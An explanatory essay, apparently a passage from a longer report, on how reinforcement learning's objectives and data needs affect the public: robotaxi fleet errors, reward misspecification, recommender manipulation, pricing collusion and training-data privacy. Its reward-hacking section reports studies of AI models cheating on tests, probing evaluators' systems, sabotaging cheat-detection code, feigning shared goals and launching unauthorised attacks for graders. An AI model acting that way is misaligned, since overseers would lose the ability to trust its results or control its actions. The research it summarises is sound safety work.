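Suppose seven cars approach a confusing row of cones on the same night, and each has a 1% chance of driving through it. If seven people drive the cars independently, the chance that all seven drive through is one in 100 trillion. If one policy controls all the cars and they see exactly the same scene, the chance is 1%. The average number of mistakes is 0.07 a night in both cases, but with the shared policy they all happen together. Real cars see slightly different scenes, so the actual chance is somewhere between these two. The incidents involving seven cars in the Bay Area in one day and three near Burlingame in November suggest that the cars' mistakes are strongly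 correlated.

Mistakes are harder for other people to deal with when several cars make them at once. A road crew can probably avoid one stray car more easily than seven. During the earlier San Francisco power cut, hundreds of cars needed help at the same time.

Shared mistakes also weaken the mileage calculation, which treats each crash as a separate event. Seven cars that repeat one error provide little more information than one car would. A long period without deaths is also less reassuring if the danger is that many cars could fail on the same night.

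A company can correct a whole fleet of robotaxis faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. Waymo installed the school-bus fix across its fleet in 12 days and the construction fix in 13, and it can withdraw every car from the motorways almost at once. However, an update can also spread a new fault across the whole fleet.

Sending each release to a few cars first can easily miss rare faults, as can Utah's staged pilot. In autumn 2025 Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the 12 school-bus citations amount to roughly one for every 1.5 million miles. A trial group with 5% of the fleet would have needed about 15 weeks to receive one. Waymo's August release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first known violation came after that, on 22 September. A simulator could have tested the new version on thousands of stopped school buses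 in much less time, but it could have exposed the fault only if someone had thought to make the cars wait behind them long enough.

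## What goes wrong when the reward leaves something out?

The aim behind Waymo's school-bus fault, keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, was sensible but led to dangerous driving in one situation. Reward functions can fail in a similar way. Training makes anything the reward leaves out a bigger problem, because it searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, including behaviour the designers would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

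Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish a reward function that fails to express what its designers wanted from one that expresses their wishes accurately but harms people whose interests they left out. Designers have good reason to fix the first kind, but a company may see no need to fix a reward that serves its interests and harms other people.

### The boat that never finished

The standard example of a reward that omits its designers' goal comes from a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, where players score points by hitting targets along the course. The game gives no points for progress around the track, but the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught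 fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why training would favour this. Suppose finishing takes 10 steps and earns 10 points at the end, while circling earns 1 point every 3 steps indefinitely. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the two policies are worth:

Finishing: 10 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.0

Circling: 0.99³ + 0.99⁶ + 0.99⁹ + … = 0.99³ / (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 32.7

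To make a reward-maximising boat finish, the designers would have to raise the prize for finishing above about 36 points or shorten the horizon. With γ = 0.9, finishing is worth 3.5 and circling 2.7, so the boat completes the race. A longer horizon made the delivery robot described earlier safer, but it leads this boat to circle instead of finishing. This is because a longer horizon helps an agent collect more of whatever the reward specifies, even when that is not what the designers want.

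DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a *shaping reward*, a reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best. Designers can avoid this by rewarding progress and penalising its loss equally. If the boat gains a point for every ten metres towards the finish and loses one for every ten metres back, a full circle earns roughly zero. This works well for a racecourse, where anyone can measure the distance to the finish, but helps much less with a task like giving good advice, where progress is harder to measure.

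An agent can also raise its score by changing what it is supposed to measure. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded for accurate financial predictions. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may leave and make the prediction come true.

### Language-model agents that cheat

The automatic checks used to reward language-model agents leave similar gaps. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) contains tasks that offer shortcuts, including skipping a verification step and tampering with the scoring functions.

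A developer who investigates only suspiciously high scores will underestimate how often a model tries to cheat, because failed attempts go unnoticed. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI models, looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3. On one set of tasks, METR started with suspiciously high scores. It then examined every run in the task families where it had found cheating and found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed.

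Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. One model, faced with a task that a set-up error had made impossible, was so persistent that it tried to reach AISI's own systems from outside. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Asking the models about their behaviour was little help, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

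In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published rates for a wide range of models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

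The size of this gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating. AISI's results fit this reading. It found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. But a model that rarely cheats in 25 scenarios may cheat more often in unfamiliar ones. The Go program KataGo learned to stop the attacks its developers had shown it, then lost to new versions of those attacks.

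Gray Swan says the target should be very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent meets 50 independent opportunities a day and has a 0.8% chance of cheating on each, the chance that it cheats at least once that day is about 33% (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). At 4.1%, it is about 88%. Real work probably offers fewer temptations than a test designed around them, so these figures are better for illustrating how small rates add up than for predicting how agents behave in an office.

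### Does learning to cheat spread?

A model that learns to cheat on coding exercises may also learn to misbehave in other ways, which is a more serious problem than the cheating itself. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published evidence of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues). They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that the training had not rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

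In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the central experiment on Llama 3.3, a model with publicly available parameters. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that cheating was the reliable way to pass. They then put the trained models in simulated situations, including one where the model could benefit by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse across these situations, but models from runs where cheating was never learned did not.

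One remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but in both studies the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. A plausible explanation is that the model already associates cheating with bad conduct in general, and the instruction breaks that association. However, Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

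Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this attitude in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model's answers favoured reward hacking, even when it was challenged. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than cheating models that had not seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour across runs compared with their 0.25 to 0.36. A developer relying only on the model's answers would have expected it to misbehave less.

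Cheating can also spread from low-stakes tasks to high-stakes ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after training on examples of low-stakes cheating, successful cheating on high-stakes tasks rose from 28% to 78%. The experiment used examples rather than rewards, and its tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made the spread easier.

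Later work from Anthropic found narrower damage than the 2025 study. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 environments that they knew to be vulnerable to reward hacking. In simulations, the model took seriously harmful actions to satisfy a grader, including unauthorised cyberattacks that it never carried out before this training. It behaved well when no grader was apparent, and the researchers found no sabotage of safety research and no attempts at self-preservation.

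Narrower damage could be harder to detect, because a safety test without an obvious score might miss it. In all these reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers deliberately made cheating rewarding. The experiments therefore show that learning to cheat can cause wider harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary training, where developers try to remove opportunities to cheat.

### When the reward serves the company

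A recommender system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its owner intended. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that such systems had changed people's preferences to make them more predictable, as well as finding content they liked. In his view, the systems had pushed users towards extreme content because people with extreme tastes are easier to predict. Whittlestone and colleagues report that Russell also said these systems had contributed substantially to the resurgence of fascism.

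A simple example shows the mechanism. Suppose a user with varied tastes clicks on 50% of recommendations. Ten angry political videos would get only a 30% click rate, but would change the user's tastes so that similar videos then got 70%. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, leaving the user alone is worth 5.0 clicks and changing the user is worth 4.4. With γ = 0.99, the values are 50 and 66. The higher discount factor gives the system a longer horizon, which a company might adopt to keep its customers satisfied, but it also makes manipulation the best policy, even though nobody programmed the system to manipulate anyone.

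Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a simple recommender on simulated users whose political views could shift. It learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, which made its later ones more successful. To prevent such manipulation, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and penalised changes that went too far from a baseline they considered safe. In simulation, the penalty avoided the manipulation and kept much of the engagement.

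Both results depend on simulated people who change in response to recommendations. Whether real people change in the same way, and by how much, is disputed. The remedy also requires someone to decide which changes count as safe, since even introducing a listener to jazz changes that person's preferences.

Field experiments have had mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no significant change in their political polarisation. In an earlier study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) examined the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans and found little evidence that YouTube's recommendations led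 people to far-right videos.

Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified angry posts about political opponents, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change how much partisan hostility people saw on X (formerly Twitter). After ten days, people who saw less hostility felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

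These findings are more compatible than they look. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and in the Facebook experiment it showed people more political content. Reducing hostility directly is more precise. Three months is also short compared with the years participants had already spent on the platforms, and their friends still used the usual feed.

The evidence that ranking can change feelings about opponents is therefore fairly good. None of these experiments tested Russell's more specific claim that optimisation makes people easier to predict. To test it, researchers would need to compare short-horizon and long-horizon recommenders over several years and measure people's preferences both on and off the service. The platforms could run this comparison far more easily than anyone else. Russell's claims about fascism go well beyond what this evidence can support.

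It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributes to the harms that people already blame on social media. Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the large platforms mostly used supervised learning with a very short horizon, although Google researchers were working on reinforcement learning for recommendations. Even a system with a short horizon can change its users by accident, because it learns from what they click on, recommends more of that, and then learns from the clicks that follow.

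### High prices that nobody programmed

A recommender also affects people who never use it. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes how editors may start writing clickbait headlines once a news recommender rewards clicks. The recommender's designers did not ask for this, and treated the supply of articles as fixed. When several learning systems respond to each other, the combined result can be even further from what anyone intended.

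Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello demonstrated this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two companies selling similar products. A simple reinforcement learning program, which used a table instead of a neural network, set each company's price. In each round, a program saw the previous prices, chose one of 15 prices, and received its own company's profit as its reward. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

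In the main version, each product cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and two companies acting as a single monopoly would charge about 1.92. The researchers measured how far profits had moved from one outcome to the other:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly. The programs typically reached a Δ between 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.85, each company earns about 0.32 per round, 44% more than the 0.22 it would earn under full competition, and customers pay the difference. Δ was lower with more companies, but it still reached 0.56 with four.

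High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price too, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both prices climbed back over the following rounds. Human cartels discourage members from undercutting each other in the same way.

One objection is that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than a thousand years. A company could train its program in a simulator first, but it would have to simulate its rivals' programs accurately. Another objection is that the result depends on how the programs are designed. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that prices fell close to the competitive level when programs also learned from what they would have earned at other prices. Real markets also have more products,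 changing demand and new competitors.

Later work has weakened the first objection. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices. The models reached high prices quickly because they did not have to learn from scratch. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

Evidence from real markets is less direct. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted it. One would expect this if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. However, the researchers had to infer from changes in pricing which stations used the software, and they could not see how it worked. The study supports concern about pricing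 algorithms but does not show that reinforcement learning caused the increase.

Each company in the simulation had given its program an ordinary business objective. An inspector would have found nothing unusual in either reward function, and would have had to look at market prices to see the problem.

### Who sets the objective for a street?

Gilbert and colleagues apply similar reasoning to roads. They argue that engineers simplify what a car has to take into account. At a four-way stop, a car might consider only its distance from other vehicles and ignore a pedestrian's gaze, a driver's wave or a horn. People who rely on those signals then have to adapt to the car. If one company's fleet came to dominate a city, the authorities might redesign streets to suit it. In effect, Gilbert and colleagues write, "roads are being privatized".

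Pedestrians have had to adapt to new vehicles before. In the early twentieth century, they largely gave up control of American streets to cars, and people began to treat walking in the road as an offence called jaywalking. In 2018 Andrew Ng, a board member of the self-driving company Drive.ai, suggested that developers work with government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate", since safety depended on more than the quality of the technology.

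The record of robotaxis so far mostly goes against the argument. Waymo's 3,000 cars are spread over several cities and do not dominate any of them. When the cars drove into roadworks, California barred them from motorways until Waymo could show that they had improved, rather than changing how it lays out roadworks to suit them.

The San Francisco power cut fits the argument better. Gilbert and colleagues had predicted that public bodies would end up working to support a fleet operator's design choices. This happened for one evening, when firefighters moved stalled cars and dispatchers spent hours on the company's hotline. Gilbert and colleagues call this a form of *monopsony*, the power of a single buyer, but that is a loose use of the term because the company was not paying for the help.

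The jaywalking precedent also shows that none of this requires reinforcement learning, because many manufacturers and millions of human drivers brought that change about. A learned fleet adds the ability to pursue one objective across thousands of cars. Suppose that sending 1,000 robotaxis a day down a residential street saves each one 30 seconds, or about 8 hours in total. The extra traffic delays 400 residents by two minutes each, or about 13 hours. If the reward counts only passengers' time, the fleet uses the street, and the city loses about 5 hours a day overall.

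A company can reasonably decide how its cars trade comfort against speed for its own passengers, but it has a much weaker claim to decide how long other people wait to cross the road. A city could set limits on the results, such as the average delay at crossings or the number of cars on a small street, and leave the company to work within them. The city wouldn't need to write the reward function, and the same limits would apply to a fleet that had learned by some other method.

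### Learning the reward from people

Designers struggle to write down what they want, so researchers have tried to build systems that learn it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the system watches people perform a task and infers a reward function that would explain their behaviour. Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race, so a system that learned from them would probably do the same.

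Some versions assign probabilities to several possible reward functions. Suppose a garden robot has seen people walk around a flower bed. It assigns a 90% probability to a reward function under which a shortcut across the bed is worth 1 point, and 10% to one under which it is worth −20. The average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the robot goes around. This caution is sensible, but it works only if the correct reward function is among the possibilities.

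Demonstrations also contain people's mistakes. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and a system trained only on their driving could learn to do the same.

Developers of language models more often ask people to compare two answers. A common method gives each answer a score r and assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 60% of people prefer A, the formula gives A a score about 0.4 higher. Training that only maximises the score will produce A every time, even though 40% of people prefer B. Liu (2023), in *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, expects the method to do more good than harm but considers conflicting values an unresolved problem. Collecting judgements is also expensive, and it is hard to tell from a ranking why someone preferred one answer.

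Agents can hack a learned reward like any other. OpenAI warned in 2016 that a neural network trained to produce rewards might give high scores in situations unrelated to the real goal. An agent that searches hard for reward is likely to find those situations.

These methods help more when a reward produces behavior its designers didn't want than when it harms other people. The feedback usually comes from users or paid reviewers, and nobody asks the residents of a street that robotaxis use as a shortcut. Someone who compares two videos also cannot see how a thousand similar videos would affect a viewer.

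### Keeping several objectives apart

Another approach, *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, keeps the objectives separate instead of combining them into one number. It produces several policies that strike different balances, or one policy that people can adjust afterwards. Suppose a video service trains three policies. Under policy A, users watch 60 minutes a day and regret 5% of the videos they watch. Under policy B, they watch 50 minutes and regret 2%, and under policy C, they watch 45 minutes and regret 3%. Anyone who wants more viewing and less regret can reject C, because B is better on both counts. Choosing between A and B depends on how much extra regret ten more minutes of viewing is worth, which the people concerned have to decide because no algorithm can settle it for them.

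This makes the choice visible and lets the service change policies later without starting again. It does not ensure that the right people make the choice, since the company could still pick A from the three policies. The method also cannot balance an objective that nobody measured. If nobody asked about regret, A would look like the best policy in every respect.

For this reason, Gilbert and colleagues want developers to measure many aspects of behaviour that are not part of the reward. They also suggest removing parts of the reward one at a time to see how the policy changes, which can reveal that a minor term causes most of the behaviour. Their proposed Reward Reports would require companies to publish such results, which outsiders could then use to challenge a company's choices.

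## What data do these systems need, and who is recorded to supply it?

Some remedies for a poor reward function, such as measuring viewers' regret or learning from demonstrations, require more information about people. Whittlestone and colleagues warned in 2021 that wider use of deep reinforcement learning gives companies and governments more reason to watch what people do, because the method needs so much data, especially if a system keeps learning after release.

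They were particularly concerned that city infrastructure might need sensors all over a city, and that online services might build ever more detailed models of their users. They expected groups that already face discrimination to suffer most. For example, a city that installs sensors to save energy might later use them for policing or for tracking immigrants.

The same paper contains the main counter-argument, that developers have less reason to record the real world if agents can learn in simulators or from far fewer examples. Whittlestone and colleagues thought this would help mostly with initial training, because developers would still want live data for systems that keep learning.

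The amount of recorded data a simulator can replace probably depends on what the agent has to learn, because engineers have good equations for how a robot's leg moves but not for how a pedestrian decides whether to cross. Gilbert and colleagues observe that data for robots come from the robots themselves or from simulation, while systems that deal with people rely on records of mass behaviour.

### Why a system's own experience is worth more

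Recordings of people show what people do in the situations they get into, so the recordings rarely include examples of recovering from a machine's mistakes.

Suppose a program learns to drive by copying recordings of human drivers and has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. If it always recovers, it makes about one mistake in 100 steps. If its first mistake instead puts the car in a position that appears in none of the recordings, and it then gets every later step wrong, about 37 of the 100 steps will be wrong on average. Records of the program's own driving include those positions and what happened next, so developers can train on them.

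Reinforcement learning also needs data on how well the policy's own actions turned out. In a 2025 example from the makers of Cursor Tab, a code suggestion earns a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the best policy makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Logs from an older version of the policy are a poor guide to p because programmers were responding to different suggestions.

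Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving its cars. Its driverless mileage is now far larger, and the company claims there is "simply no substitute" for it. Test drives with a person at the wheel are less informative, partly because the person may take over just as the situation becomes difficult.

If Waymo is right, companies with large fleets have an advantage. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so they record a once-in-a-million-miles event about four times a week. A rival with 100 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would record one every ten weeks.

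Waymo has an interest in this argument, and its account doesn't compare a Driver trained on driverless miles with one trained without them. Its first driverless cars must have learned without data from driverless miles, so a newcomer can start the same way. The advantage is probably real for rare events but small for ordinary driving, where another thousand examples of a green light add very little.

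### Cars film their riders and everyone else

Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* counts 29 external cameras on each Waymo car. Waymo (2026) says in its privacy policy that it also records video inside the car during trips. It records sound in the cabin only when a rider is on a call with support staff or turns on the microphones. The policy sets no fixed limit on how long Waymo keeps footage. Waymo can keep some information for as long as is reasonably necessary for purposes that include improving its products.

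Riders accept this recording as a condition of the trip, but pedestrians and other drivers have no such choice, even though the footage can include their faces and number plates.

The two kinds of footage are used for different kinds of training. After a draft privacy setting leaked in April 2025, Waymo told Gizmodo that it used rider data to train models for tasks such as checking that cars are clean and finding lost items. Developers normally train models for such recognition tasks on labelled examples. Training on the outside footage is closer to reinforcement learning, because Waymo turns recorded street scenes into simulations in which its Driver practises.

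Those simulations can use entirely artificial camera images, built from a compact description of the scene. In principle, Waymo could therefore keep a pedestrian's movements and discard the face, but its policy doesn't commit it to doing so.

Uber collects road footage from cars with human drivers and shares it with companies developing autonomous vehicles. It deliberately leaves faces unblurred because, according to its *Responsibly collecting roadway data*, eye contact or a quick turn of the head can reveal that someone is about to cross. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Data Privacy* instead recommends that operators blur faces and number plates on collection where possible, and otherwise show why they need them. Uber's reason is plausible for faces near a kerb, but it doesn't justify keeping number plates readable.

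One recording can also reach several companies. Under its *Privacy Policy*, the German transport company MOIA is jointly responsible with the British driving-software developer Wayve for video from certain test vehicles. A third company, Mobileye, processes the video for its own purposes.

### When the police want the footage

Footage that a company collected for driving can become evidence. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* describes how Los Angeles police used a Waymo recording to look for a hit-and-run driver. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* mentions at least nine search warrants for Waymo footage, though that count is old. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said the company will challenge or reject requests that lack a valid legal basis, such as a warrant.

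That promise doesn't cover cases where Waymo itself contacts the police. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the company alerted officers in San Mateo, California, to two teenagers in one of its cars. The police alleged that the 15-year-olds were drinking and firing gel beads from a toy gun out of the window. According to FindLaw, Waymo's software flagged the behaviour, and an employee watching the live camera feed made the report.

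Waymo may well have been right to act if the teenagers were putting people at risk. But its software can check every trip across the fleet, while a taxi driver who calls the police about a passenger has usually seen only that one trip.

### Chores on camera

Makers of household robots need examples of housework, and a market now supplies them. Yang, reporting for CNN, describes people who strap smartphones to their heads and film themselves doing chores. PetaPixel's *People Are Wearing Cameras While Cleaning to Teach AI* (2026) reports that hundreds of people do this in Los Angeles. The startup Micro1 pays contractors in countries including Kenya, the Philippines, India and Brazil around $15 an hour, according to Humanoid Guide's *Gig Workforce Emerges to Train Humanoid Robots*. In March 2026 the delivery company DoorDash launched an app that pays its couriers to record chores, Ground News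 reports.

Some people film their paid work instead. *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) describes Ponni, 55, who makes flower garlands at a roadside in Bengaluru and was paid to work with a phone strapped to her forehead. She expects the next generation doing work like hers to "face a problem".

These workers know about the camera and are usually paid to wear it, so their agreement is better evidence of consent than a pedestrian's silence. Agreement is weaker evidence in a factory, where workers could lose their jobs for refusing. Outlook Business' *Meta Halts Employee Tracking Initiative MCI Amid Privacy Breach* reports that Indian factory workers often wear head cameras or smart glasses while folding and packing. Relatives who walk into a kitchen during filming may not have agreed to be recorded.

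Most of this footage is better suited to imitation than to reinforcement learning. A video of someone folding a towel includes no reward, and it shows human hands rather than a robot's motors. Developers can still use it to give a robot a reasonable starting policy, which reduces the exploration needed when the robot later improves that policy through trial and error.

Robots in customers' homes could supply more useful data. 1X offered its humanoid, Neo, for $20,000, with deliveries due in 2026 (Coacci, 2025, *Not even blue-collar jobs are safe from automation*). *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reported that the robot still needed help with its chores in February 2026. In 2025, 1X planned to let an employee take control remotely and see the home through the robot's cameras. Owners would have to approve each session, and could put rooms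 off limits and have people blurred. A remote session records data from the robot's own cameras and motors, so it is more useful for training than head-camera video. The owner can agree to the session, but a visitor may not know that someone is watching.

### Meta records its own staff

In April 2026 Meta began recording how its American employees used their computers, with software that also took occasional screenshots. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reported that the aim was to build agents that can do office work. Meta wanted examples of simple actions that its models still performed poorly, such as using dropdown menus.

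According to DIGIT, Mark Zuckerberg told staff in May that the models "learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were more intelligent on average than the contractors it could hire to supply such examples.

Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, at first told employees there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop. After more than 1,500 employees signed a petition, Meta let them pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*.

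On 18 June Meta discovered that staff across the company could open the recorded data, which reportedly included private conversations. Engineers issued a fix within four hours, but it didn't work. Meta suspended the programme on 22 June after an engineer warned that the data were still exposed. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. The programme was still suspended on 11 September, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Meta has said that taking part will be optional if the programme returns.

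Meta's benefit from the recordings is unclear. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that one manager said the data had not gone into the latest models, while Bosworth called the data more useful than expected. Meta has also not explained whether it wanted the recordings for imitation or reinforcement learning. Mouse movements and keystrokes suit imitation learning better, since a reinforcement learning agent can practise on copies of office software.

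Other companies have looked elsewhere for office data. OpenAI asked contractors in January 2026 to upload real work from previous jobs after removing confidential material, according to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*. The contractors could consent for themselves, but many of the documents probably belonged to their former employers.

### Chats and coding sessions

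People produce data when they use chatbots and coding tools. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats and coding sessions unless users opted out. For users who did not opt out, it extended data storage from 30 days to five years. OpenAI also let individual ChatGPT users opt out at that time. Both companies excluded business customers from training by default.

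If a setting is on by default, leaving it on is weak evidence of agreement, because many people never change defaults. Users also paste in emails and documents about colleagues or patients, who never see the terms.

Such terms permit training, but they don't show what a company does with the data or which method it uses. Cursor Tab is a much clearer case because its users' responses determine the reward. It also most closely matches the 2021 prediction, since it needs a steady supply of those responses.

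### What two privacy techniques protect

Whittlestone and colleagues mention two technical remedies, federated learning and differential privacy.

*Federated learning* keeps the raw recordings on the device that made them:

1. A central server sends the current network to many phones, cars or robots.
2. Each device trains its copy on its own data.
3. The device sends back the changes to the network's parameters, but not the data.
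4. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to devices with more data, and sends out the improved network.

Suppose training on one robot's 100 examples raises a parameter by 0.2, and training on another robot's 300 examples raises it by 0.4. The server raises the parameter by 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.35.

A leak from the server would then not expose video of anyone's kitchen. However, the robots still record people, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct parts of the data from the parameter changes. The method also requires more computing power on each device. The biggest drawback for safety may be that engineers cannot watch the recording of a near miss to find out what went wrong.

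*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about one person from the finished product. For every possible result, it requires:

P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data)

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result. Developers set the limit by choosing ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, a person's data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 5, the factor is about 148, which is very little protection. To train a network with differential privacy, developers limit how much each person's data can change it and then add random noise.

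The noise added by differential privacy does the most damage to information about rare events. Suppose a city publishes how many people cross at each junction, with the privacy parameter ε set to 0.1. The standard method changes each count by about 10 on average, which hardly matters for a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 10 useless. A driving system has the same difficulty because it often most needs to learn about unusual pedestrians.

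The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If developers set ε = 0.1 for each video clip and a commuter appears in 50 clips, the commuter's overall ε is 5. To set ε for each person instead, they would have to link the clips that show the same commuter, which is itself a privacy problem.

The techniques work well together because one keeps recordings on the device and the other limits what the trained network reveals. Waymo's policy and Uber's notice mention neither. Uber relies on encryption, access limits, and contracts that forbid its partners from identifying anyone.

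### What the law offers a bystander

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers footage in which someone is identifiable, even if the company using it doesn't want to identify them. The company needs a legal basis for using the footage, but consent is only one option. Waymo and Uber both rely on *legitimate interests* to train or improve driving systems with road footage. This basis requires a lawful purpose, a real need for the data, and a judgement that the interests of the people in the footage don't outweigh the company's.

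The company makes that judgement first, and a regulator or court may review it later. Waymo says it has carried out the balancing test and will provide more information on request. Publishing the test would make it easier to challenge.

The GDPR also restricts reusing personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one. A company that collected video only to settle insurance claims would have to justify training on it. Waymo largely avoids this problem by listing research and product development among its purposes from the start.

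People in Europe can ask for their data, object to its use and, in some cases, have it deleted. Waymo has a form for people in Britain whom its exterior cameras may have filmed. Anyone who asks for access has to give a precise time and place, but few pedestrians note exactly when a robotaxi passed them. Waymo then sends about 30 seconds of video, blurred to protect other people in the shot.

Even if a company deletes a recording, a network already trained on it keeps what it learned unless the company retrains it without that recording. European data-protection authorities advised in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should decide case by case whether it is.

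The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but some states, including California, give residents rights to see and delete their data. Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* explains that US employers can generally monitor staff if they give notice. A legal scholar cited in The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* thinks a scheme like Meta's would probably break the GDPR. European regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as freely given, because employers have so much power over their staff.

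### Has the 2021 prediction come true?

Companies are recording more people to train machines, as Whittlestone and colleagues expected, but reinforcement learning explains only part of the increase. A robotaxi needs cameras to see the road regardless of how its developers trained it. Head-camera footage and office recordings are mainly useful for imitation learning, and companies might want them even without reinforcement learning.

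Reinforcement learning may reduce the demand for some recordings. An agent that can practise needs tasks and a way to score its attempts, and companies can pay experts to provide both. Token Runner reports that doctors, lawyers and bankers write such tasks and grade the answers, and that typical pay for training AI ranges from $20 to $200 an hour. One platform, Mercor, says it pays out more than $2 million a day. These experts know what they are supplying, and nobody has to record them at their ordinary jobs.

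Simulation has largely replaced data collection where the problem is physical, such as with four-legged robots and Meta's cooling policy. Driving is different because the simulator needs realistic people. Waymo can turn one recorded street into many artificial ones, so it needs fewer recordings for a given amount of practice. But this technique also makes each unusual recording more valuable, which gives the company a reason to keep it.

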